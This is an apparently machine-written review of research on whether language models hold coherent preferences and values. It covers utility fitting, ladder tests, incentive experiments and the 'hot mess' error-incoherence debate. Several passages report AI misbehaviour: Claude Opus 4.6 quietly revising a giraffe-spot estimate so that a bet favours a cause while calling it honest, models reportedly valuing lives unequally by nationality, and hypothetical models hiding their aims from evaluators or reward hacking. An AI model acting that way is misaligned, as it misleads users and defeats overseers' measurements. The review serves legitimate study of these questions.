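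Because choices vary between runs, evaluators can ask how likely a cycle is when they draw one choice for each pair. A cycle can run in either direction, so here the probability is 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%. A model that picks at random has a cycle probability of 0.5³ + 0.5³, or 25%. If a model instead ranks the drafts A, B, C, and picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time and A over C 99% of the time, the probability is

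0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 1.8%

A model therefore gets a low figure only if its choices are decisive as well as consistent. A model that is indifferent between all three drafts has coherent preferences in the formal sense, but if it breaks ties at random, a quarter of its triples will be cycles.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to 23 models and 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes and combined the results, so a model that answers "A" in both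 orders counts as choosing each outcome half the time.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test in full, so the software concentrates on pairs whose estimated utilities are close. It then fits a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

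where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(1), or 84%. The formula gives x more than a 50% chance only if x has the higher mean, so it can't reproduce the cycle of drafts. How well it predicts choices left out of the fit is therefore a measure of coherence.

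Larger models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. The probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

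The researchers interpret greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but the formal definition allows indifference, so a model with many ties isn't necessarily incomplete. They also acknowledge that decisive choices could still form a random pattern, so the evidence on cycles and fit matters more.

### The argument from choices to values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

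1. A model's forced choices express preferences and are not products of the question format.
2. These preferences are complete and transitive enough for one utility function to fit them.
3. The function reflects what the model favours about the outcomes, so it extends to new and altered ones.
4. The function also guides what the model does outside the choice task.
5. A system guided by a stable utility function in this way has values.

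If a utility function fits a model's choices well, the choices form a consistent ranking, but the model doesn't necessarily value the outcomes it ranks higher. For example, a program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet never produces a cycle, and a utility function fits its choices perfectly, yet those choices depend only on spelling.

Mazeika and colleagues translated the outcomes into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, changed the option labels and placed the choices after long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. Translation would change an alphabetical ranking, so these models' rankings must depend largely on what the outcomes mean.

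The researchers also tested behaviour outside the two-option format. In one question, the model had to name the painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, far more often than chance if there are many paintings to choose from. But naming a painting to save is still stating a preference, so the result doesn't show that the ranking affects other kinds of work.

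### Preferences that the question format creates or hides

A model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot directly express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that some models do so by always giving the same letter. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. Across many models, combining the answers from both orders made the utilities fit the models' choices better. An evaluator who used only one order could mistake a habit of answering "A" for a preference.

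The repeated "A" might instead mean that the model can't compare the two outcomes. Improving one of them slightly would test this. A chooser that is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take $3,100 over the car. If the model still has no preference between $3,100 and the car, but prefers $3,100 to $3,000, its indifference is not transitive and no exact utility function fits its choices. A test that uses sums as far apart as $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 can't distinguish exact indifference from an inability to compare.

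An explicit neutral option had a much larger effect in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). For every pair of 11 countries, GPT-4o rated its preference between saving the life of a person from one country or the other. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, its ratings produced a hierarchy of countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all the countries had the same score.

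The paper aims this result at one of the most striking claims in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this exchange rate from choices between different numbers of lives. For each country they fitted a curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a. When b₁ − b₂ is 0.69, the rate is 2 to 1 if a is 1, but 10 to 1 if a is 0.3. A modest leaning towards one country thus becomes a dramatic exchange rate if the model pays little attention to the number of lives.

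*Randomness, Not Representation* only compared one life with one life, so its result doesn't fully refute the claim. A model that chooses by the number of lives, regardless of nationality, should save five Americans rather than one Japanese person, even without a neutral option. Choosing "No preference" also doesn't prove indifference, since training may have taught the model to give that answer whenever it is available. A decisive test would include both unequal numbers of lives and a neutral option.

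Models' choices also vary with other changes in format. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favour equal splits when they divide money in simple games, but that reframing the game, for instance by masking its social context, changes their choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) study the mismatch between the values a model endorses and the choices it makes in context. They criticize the heavy reliance on two-option prompts because the answers mix genuine preferences with other influences.

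Asking for amounts is a stricter test than asking for choices. If a person would pay $40 for a lamp and $25 for a mug, swapping the mug for the lamp should be worth $15 to them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models make such estimates from people's descriptions of what they like, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. This shows that a model can give inconsistent numbers in a task that depends on utility, but not that its own choices are incoherent, because the models were judging other people's preferences.

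### Improving an outcome step by step

A ranking that reflects what a model values should change sensibly when an outcome gets better. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 "ladders" based on outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Each ladder has seven versions of one outcome, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above. The versions differ in quality or intensity rather than in the number of items. For example, a poor generator becomes an excellent one.

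Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, human reviewers picked out 35 that needed revision, and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps. The tested models then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each, with the order reversed in half the trials. For each ladder and fixed statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates. The curve passes if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

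A drop means the choices don't fit one ranking. For example, a model might prefer an excellent generator to a good one and a good generator to a holiday, but prefer the holiday to the excellent generator.

On average, 59.5% of curves passed, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations. The table gives results for some of them, in percent.

| Model | Picked the better step within a ladder | Curves that never fell | Curves with a significant trend |
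|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2 | 80.1 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5, no reasoning | 98.6 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning | 97.5 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning | 99.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 98.4 | 54.1 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4 | 58.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.0 | 41.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, reasoning | 98.5 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
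| GPT-5.4 nano, no reasoning | 95.8 | 25.3 | 86.1 |

Models nearly always chose the better of two steps when they compared them directly, but their choices did not preserve that order when they compared each step with something else. This challenges the claim that the fitted utilities extend to altered outcomes. Cycles may also be more common among close variants than among the triples in *Utility Engineering*, most of which probably involved very different outcomes.

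Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score for all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered it for GLM-4.5.

The pass rate understates how orderly the models are, because a single drop fails the whole curve. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 8.3% chance of a drop, only 59.5% of curves would pass. The lowest pass rate, 10.1%, belongs to the base version of GLM-4.5, which Ajayi and colleagues scored by its token probabilities instead of its answers. Its curves were very close to a steady trend, so most of its drops were probably tiny.

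In a Thurstonian model, a better step can be chosen over the fixed statement less often than a worse one. Suppose the fixed statement has a mean utility of 0. A step with a mean of 1 and a combined variance of 1 is chosen over it 84% of the time, but a better step with a mean of 1.2 and a combined variance of 2.25 is chosen only 79% of the time. The ladder test therefore requires more than the kind of coherence that Mazeika and colleagues claimed to find.

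The test is too lenient in another respect, because a flat curve passes. A program that always rejected the ladder outcome would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate, but its average curves are notably flat and many show no significant trend. Reasoning also reduced the share of significant trends in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of their improvement may come from responding less to the steps. A flat curve can still be reasonable if the fixed statement is far better or far worse than every step.

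Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may not distinguish between some neighbouring steps. They also suggest that models are least coherent on topics where the training data conflict, such as religion and personal freedom. However, the religion category contains only one ladder and the personal freedom category only three, too few to support this explanation.

### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

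A model could rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post, begins by repeating the choice experiment with seven models and four kinds of outcome: lives saved by nationality, lives saved by religion, animals saved by species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and the worst of the 28 fits reached 0.889. The post reports that the rankings were mostly sensible, with more lives preferred to fewer and elephants to cockroaches. The repeat experiment also reproduced some of the disturbing rankings by nationality and religion.

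The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the promised outcome, which was from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the texts without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to find out whether the judges could detect a change in effort at all.

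| Difference between the two prompts | Text whose wins count | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Explicit call for effort, or none | Call for effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome had no significant effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the call for effort improved the work in 25. Each combination had about 300 comparisons, so a win rate below roughly 59% would not have counted as significant. The pooled result is stronger evidence because it is consistent with an advantage of at most a few percentage points.

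Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out several other explanations. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger effects, and allowing the models to reason made no difference on essays. The models weren't already doing their best, because asking for effort produced clearly better texts than the ordinary ones, while offering a high-ranked outcome did not. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt that promised nothing.

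This is good evidence against the claim that fitted utilities guide behaviour in general, but it doesn't show that the models have no values. A conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another and still work equally hard for both. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. They did produce worse work when the promised outcome was harmful, but Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that training had probably taught models to avoid, so this effect may come from safety training and not from the rankings. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models.

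### Where preferences do affect behaviour

The effect of a preference seems to depend on the task. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied models' preferences between entities. According to Zhou and Ackerman, those preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

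*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's values can affect answers that should be neutral. In one task, a user asks for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet that gives money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. In one run, the good cause would receive the money if the estimate was at most 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. Its summarized reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

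In the giraffe task, the model's estimate alone determines where the money goes, while in the writing competition, better work only raises the chance of winning against unknown rivals. That difference may explain why only one of the experiments found an effect, but no study has compared the two set-ups directly.

In several of these tasks, Betley and colleagues inferred the model's values from the same behaviour that the values were supposed to explain. Their test with leisure activities avoids this circularity by asking models how much they like various activities and then, in a separate conversation, asking them to pick one of two at random for a user. In the GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models, the supposedly random picks correlated with the stated preferences. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured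 the recipient, which conflicts with the general claim that preferences never affect effort.

### Whether the ranking belongs to the model

A literature search found no reply from Mazeika and colleagues to the ladder or incentive tests. Their strongest remaining evidence comes from probes they trained to predict an outcome's utility from a model's hidden state. In larger models, these probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* later found a direction in the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B that tracks which tasks the model prefers, even when a new prompt changes those preferences.

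That study supports the view that a model's choices have a common internal basis, but complicates the claim that the model has one set of values. MATS, a research programme that lists the study, reports that a probe trained on the usual helpful assistant also predicts and steers the choices of other personas, including an evil persona whose preferences are largely opposite to the assistant's.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) reports similar evidence from a model prompted to play American politicians. The model's utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A stable ranking may therefore describe the character a model is playing, and a different prompt can produce a different ranking.

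## Scattered errors and systematic errors

A system that ranks outcomes consistently could still pursue the wrong outcome on every run. A system can also fail by making a different mistake each time, without pursuing any particular outcome. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured that this second kind of failure becomes more typical as systems become more intelligent, and called the idea the hot mess theory. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, developed a measure based on this conjecture, called error-incoherence, and applied it to language models. Critics objected to the measure's name and to the paper's conclusions about AI risk.

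### The hot mess hypothesis

A well-known argument about AI risk holds that a superintelligent system would be so effective at reaching its goal that even a small error in that goal could be disastrous. Sohl-Dickstein points out that this argument assumes the system would be "supercoherent", meaning far more consistent in its behavior than any human or human institution. Humans are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. When language models misbehave, they are rarely pursuing a rival goal, and their behavior often depends on details such as the phrasing of the prompt or the random seed.

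To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organizations. Five people then ranked these entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence on average ranked lower for coherence on average.

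The survey measured opinions, and the raters often disagreed about coherence. They were asked to consider both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A person who competently pursues many unrelated aims could meet the second criterion but not the first. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests that people may judge intelligent creatures to be less coherent simply because their plans are harder to understand.

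Readers who discussed *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on the forum LessWrong raised a similar doubt. One of the post's diagrams places a thermostat among the most coherent systems, and several readers suspected that raters had taken "coherent" to mean "easy to describe". An oak tree is easy to describe, but it would never pull a lever to get water, even if it needed some, so a system that is easy to describe does not necessarily pursue goals coherently.

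Selection may also explain part of the result for organizations. Suppose intelligence and coherence are unrelated, but an organization becomes well known only if it is highly intelligent or highly coherent. Any well-known organization that isn't highly intelligent must then be highly coherent, so a list of well-known organizations will show a negative correlation that doesn't exist among organizations in general.

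A longer reply in the same discussion accepts the survey result for the sake of argument but denies that it is reassuring. Humans may be less coherent than amoebas, but they kill huge numbers of them whenever they clean a sink. A less coherent system can still do more harm if its power grows faster than its coherence falls. Sohl-Dickstein had acknowledged this possibility and treated an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability triples while that share falls from 80% to 50%, effectiveness still nearly doubles.

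### Splitting an error into bias and variance

A footnote to the 2023 post restated the hypothesis in statistical terms, and Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, built their measurement on it. Statisticians divide the average squared error of repeated predictions into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and their own average. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

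Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

It runs from 0, when every run makes the same mistake, to 1, when the mistakes cancel out in the average.

An answer to a multiple-choice question can be written as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the first of four options is right, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). A wrong choice such as (0, 1, 0, 0) has a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, and the right choice has an error of 0.

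Suppose a model picks the right option in 40% of runs and each of the others in 20%. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and

Error = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

Bias² = 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48

Variance = 1.2 − 0.48 = 0.72

Its error-incoherence is 0.72/1.2, or 0.6. The table compares it with two other imaginary models.

| Answers to the question | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
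| The same wrong option every time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 40% of the time, other options 20% each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Right 90% of the time, one wrong option 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row has the highest error-incoherence, even though it is the most accurate and the more consistent of the two models whose answers vary. It usually answers correctly and only occasionally gives a different answer, so nearly all of its small error is variance. The model in the first row makes what earlier sections called a self-consistent error, so its error-incoherence is 0.

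On a single question, the formula itself creates this link between accuracy and error-incoherence. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly with probability p. If all its wrong answers are the same, its error-incoherence is p. If they are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it is (1 + 2p)/3. Any other pattern of errors gives a value between these two, so error-incoherence on a four-option question is never lower than accuracy.

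The same limit doesn't apply to a whole test. A model that always answers nine questions correctly and repeats one wrong answer on the tenth has an accuracy of 90% and an error-incoherence of 0. Error-incoherence for a test depends mostly on the questions the model gets wrong, and on whether it gets them wrong every time or only sometimes.

### The version behind the main results

For their main results, Hägele and colleagues use a different version of the formula, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right option in each run. The KL version also replaces the ordinary average with a geometric one. With two options, this amounts to averaging log-odds, as in the repaired forecasts of Paleka and colleagues.

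Suppose a model assigns the correct one of two options a probability of 90% in one run and 50% in another. The normalized geometric average is 75%, so the bias is −ln 0.75 = 0.288. The total error is (0.105 + 0.693)/2 = 0.399, which leaves 0.111 for variance. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, or 0.28. Using squared error instead gives 0.31.

The two versions can differ much more when a model answers only with a letter. Each letter then counts as a probability of 1 for one option and 0 for the rest, and the logarithm of 0 is infinite. The researchers' software therefore replaces 0 with about 10⁻¹². With letter answers, the KL version would give the model that is right 40% of the time a score of 0.999 instead of 0.6. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends under both versions, but the scores are not interchangeable.

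For the main multiple-choice results, the commercial models had to state a probability for every option. This lets a model express uncertainty without changing its answer from run to run. A model that states 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% every time has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that instead picks one option at random with those probabilities scores 0.6 in the squared-error version. The score therefore depends partly on how the evaluator lets a model report its uncertainty.

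### The experiments

The main tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available by the summer of 2025. Measuring error required a definite target for each task.

| Task | What counts as error | Measure of length |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | Probability given to wrong options | Reasoning tokens |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) | Failed unit tests, which check parts of the program | Actions |
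| Model-Written Evals (questions about safety-related behaviour, such as self-preservation) | Departure from the answer labelled as desirable | Reasoning tokens |
| Small models trained to act as an optimizer | Distance from the lowest point of a function | Steps |

The models answered each GPQA and MMLU question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of solved examples in the prompt, so the variance on these tests includes sensitivity to the examples as well as random sampling. For the safety questions and software repairs, the researchers ran the same task 30 times. In a check with 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the averages for the whole test stabilized at about 30 answers per question, but the values for individual questions did not.

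On SWE-bench, a unit test's error-incoherence equals its pass rate. If a test passes in 24 of 30 runs, its error is 0.2, its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. By this measure, an agent's errors are highly incoherent if it usually repairs a fault but sometimes fails, and perfectly coherent if it never repairs the fault.

In the optimizer experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They had about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Each model then generated 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The models always picked the most probable token, so the variation came from the different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at one problem.

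### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Across all tasks and models, error-incoherence was higher when the model reasoned or acted for longer. On GPQA, both bias and variance were higher on questions that led to longer reasoning, but variance rose more steeply. Hägele and colleagues say their most robust finding is that variance dominates on long tasks.

This pattern could reflect the questions more than the reasoning. Models tend to reason longer on questions they find hard, and they are less accurate on them. Longer reasoning may also indicate that a question is ambiguous. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared how long models reasoned about the likelihood of a conclusion with how much people disagreed about it. The rank correlation was 0.50 for Gemini 3, the highest of the models tested. An ambiguous question can lead to both longer reasoning and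 more varied answers, even if the length itself has no effect.

Errors in the answer key may also contribute to the trend, because the calculation assumes that every key is correct. If the key for an easy question is wrong, a good model will give the true answer in every run, and the formula will count this as a systematic error. Such questions would lower error-incoherence most where models make few other mistakes, which is also where their reasoning is short. The study doesn't estimate how much of the trend this could explain.

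To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question at their median length, so both halves covered the same questions. Accuracy was nearly the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer answers. They found a similar difference on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

One critic of the study replies that length may still depend on the question in a subtler way. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a longer one could make any of them seem plausible. On a four-option question with letter answers and 40% accuracy, the squared-error score is 0.4 if all the wrong answers are the same and 0.6 if they are spread evenly. The longer half could therefore score higher because long arguments can lead to more of the wrong options, even if the model is no less reliable when it reasons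 for longer.

The split rules out one kind of confounding but can't establish that longer reasoning causes scattered errors. A model may also write more in a particular run because it has already become confused. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) favours this explanation for some models. It sorted each model's solutions to MATH-500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy in the longest group was 84.4%, only a few points below its peak. Long reasoning was therefore a much stronger sign of error in DeepSeek-R1. However, the groups mix different problems, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the errors were scattered.

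Deliberately changing the length of reasoning gives better evidence about cause. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy on GPQA improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If extra reasoning always scattered the errors, error-incoherence would have risen. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives models more chance to detect and correct mistakes, but the companies don't publish how these settings work. The effect of the budget was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and naturally long runs.

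These results suggest that unusually long reasoning in one run is a useful sign that another run might end differently. They don't show that making the model think less would make its errors more consistent. Potash's comparison of reworded probability questions doesn't show this either, because it tested a different property, probabilistic coherence, and found no link between that and longer reasoning.

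### Whether larger models make more scattered errors

The hot mess hypothesis is about intelligence, so comparing small and large models tests it more directly than comparing reasoning lengths does. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the questions with the shortest reasoning, but higher error-incoherence on those with the longest, although they were more accurate on those questions.

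Both trends are possible because error-incoherence is the ratio of variance to total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. If a larger model cuts the squared bias to 0.25 and the variance to 0.375, its total error falls from 1 to 0.625 while its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Both kinds of error shrink, but the systematic error shrinks by a larger proportion. In the Qwen3 results, bias fell at a similar rate in every group of questions, whereas variance fell more slowly on the harder ones.

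RobertM (2026) accuses the researchers of selective emphasis in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. In their abstract, the researchers stress that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but RobertM counts more experiments in which error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger. For example, it fell in four of the five groups of questions for the Gemma 3 models and rose only slightly in the hardest group. RobertM also dismisses the small upward trends for Qwen3 as noise.

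An author of the study replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. In two of three settings, greater intelligence clearly went with more incoherence, and only the language-model tests gave mixed results. But those two settings are the 2023 opinion survey and the optimizer experiment, whose largest model had 5 million parameters, and neither is a good substitute for evidence from large language models. The language-model tests support the weaker statement in the researchers' blog post, that the relationship between intelligence and incoherence is inconsistent.

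The experiments suggest that size alone won't remove variance from the errors on difficult tasks. This matters for the original argument about risk, because a steady fall in error-incoherence with size on every kind of question would have supported the assumption that more capable models fail more systematically. In a regression on the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

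### What the name suggests

In ordinary English, an incoherent person contradicts themselves or can't follow a plan, but error-incoherence measures neither. RobertM argues that the study switches between the technical and everyday meanings, so readers may take a high score as evidence that a model can't pursue a goal. A broken model that gives the same output whatever the input would count as perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of 99.9%, even though it almost never departs from its target.

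One of the researchers accepted much of this criticism, agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also listed two properties that the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within one long run resemble each other. The second matters for agents because a model could follow one mistaken plan throughout a run and a different one in the next. Error-incoherence would then be high even though each run was internally consistent.

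The researchers then revised both the paper and the blog post. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* describes the models themselves as becoming "more incoherent" as they reason for longer. The revised paper refers instead to the models' failures and calls the measure "error-incoherence". The blog post first called the results "evidence" about future failures. It now calls them "a piece of evidence" and includes a new paragraph on the limits of the method. An author also apologized for writing the post in haste.

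The author kept the same position on the example with very low bias and variance, arguing that if such a model did pursue an unintended goal, the goal would probably differ between copies of the model and over time, which would make a coordinated failure less likely. That argument applies to the errors the evaluator has measured. A low total error means that the model does what the evaluator wants in the test, but how its rare errors divide between bias and variance doesn't show what it would do in situations the test leaves out.

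*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a different criticism of the measure. It accepts that errors become less systematic on long tasks but argues that the variance includes at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies. The formula can't separate them, so a run that loses track of its instructions, for instance, would add to the same total as one that guesses between two close options.

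### From repeated mistakes to wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and variance with accidents. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained it to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

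Most of the bias in their tests, however, is unrelated to goals. A model that chooses the same wrong answer to a chemistry question in all 30 runs may have learned a false fact or may lack a method the question requires. RobertM makes this objection to the optimizer experiment. The smallest models missed the lowest point of the function because they couldn't follow the path to it, not because they were heading toward a different point.

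The author who replied found this distinction unclear, since a lack of ability can itself produce a consistent tendency. That is true of observed behaviour, but the distinction matters for predicting how models will change as they improve. Better training would probably correct a model that can't reach its target, whereas a model that competently pursues a different target could become more harmful as its ability grows. An evaluator can't tell the two apart from the bias term alone.

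Another participant in the forum discussion defended the optimizer experiment. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. If the same held for advanced AI, a system would be less likely to become highly competent while pursuing the wrong goal. But the training data contained only one function with one lowest point, so the models had no other goal to learn. The experiment therefore shows little about which goal a model would adopt when its training is compatible with several.

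Critics also ask what the measurement would show for a model that deliberately hides its aims. One author of the study replied that such a model's errors would clearly count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. RobertM, who had objected that the study nearly assumes such models don't exist, later commented that they could look friendly while researchers were measuring them. Both claims can be true. The model would give the desired answers and add nothing to the measured bias until its hidden aim affected the outcome, and from then on the error would be systematic.

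Varied behaviour can also be deliberate and effective. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move at random with equal probability. An evaluator who treated one move as the target would count most of the player's choices as errors and much of the error as variance. The measure therefore suits tasks with one intended outcome. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their claims to well-defined targets.

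The paper qualifies its conclusion about risk by dividing bias further into two parts. The first is the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. The researchers believe the second gap was negligible in their tests, where a right answer or a passing unit test was close to what they wanted. If a task's objective were badly chosen, better models would reduce the variance and the first gap but not the second, so systematic error could come to dominate.

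This is why Hägele and colleagues recommend more attention to reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward in a way the developers didn't intend. They still defend the finding about length and the claim that larger models won't necessarily make more coherent errors. One author also argued that measured trends in the two kinds of error are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. RobertM rejects that extrapolation altogether. The experiments don't show who is right, because none of the models was close to superintelligent and none of the tasks gave a model a plausible way to pursue a large-scale goal of its own.

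### When the most common answer improves

Error-incoherence has a practical use, whatever it implies about goals, because averaging answers reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

For the model in the earlier example that is right 40% of the time, averaging would reduce the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 with groups of four and to 0.0225 with groups of 32. Error-incoherence would fall from 0.6 to 0.27 and then to 0.04. The total error would fall from 1.2 to about 0.5, but larger groups couldn't bring it below the squared bias of 0.48. Averaging wouldn't help a model that always chose the same wrong option. Averaging is also hard to use when an agent acts in the world, since the agent can't repeat an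 irreversible action and average the results.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) also provides evidence on length and spread. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train three small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. They varied how strongly the training penalized long outputs and kept the rest of the set-up as similar as possible. They then compared the resulting models, which differed in average output length, on four mathematics tests and two programming tests.

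In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. Qwen3 4B, for example, scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when its outputs averaged about 6,600 tokens. Without a length penalty, its outputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens and it scored 19.5%.

Nohara and colleagues then used two measures of how the answers to each problem were distributed. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer was right, and mode leakage is the average share of answers that differed from the most common one. An invented example with two problems and ten answers to each shows how mode accuracy can rise while ordinary accuracy falls.

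| Model | Answers to problem 1 | Answers to problem 2 | Accuracy of single answers | Mode accuracy | Mode leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter outputs | 10 right | 4 right, 6 with the same wrong answer | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Longer outputs | 7 right, 3 different wrong answers | 6 right, 4 different wrong answers | 65% | 100% | 35% |

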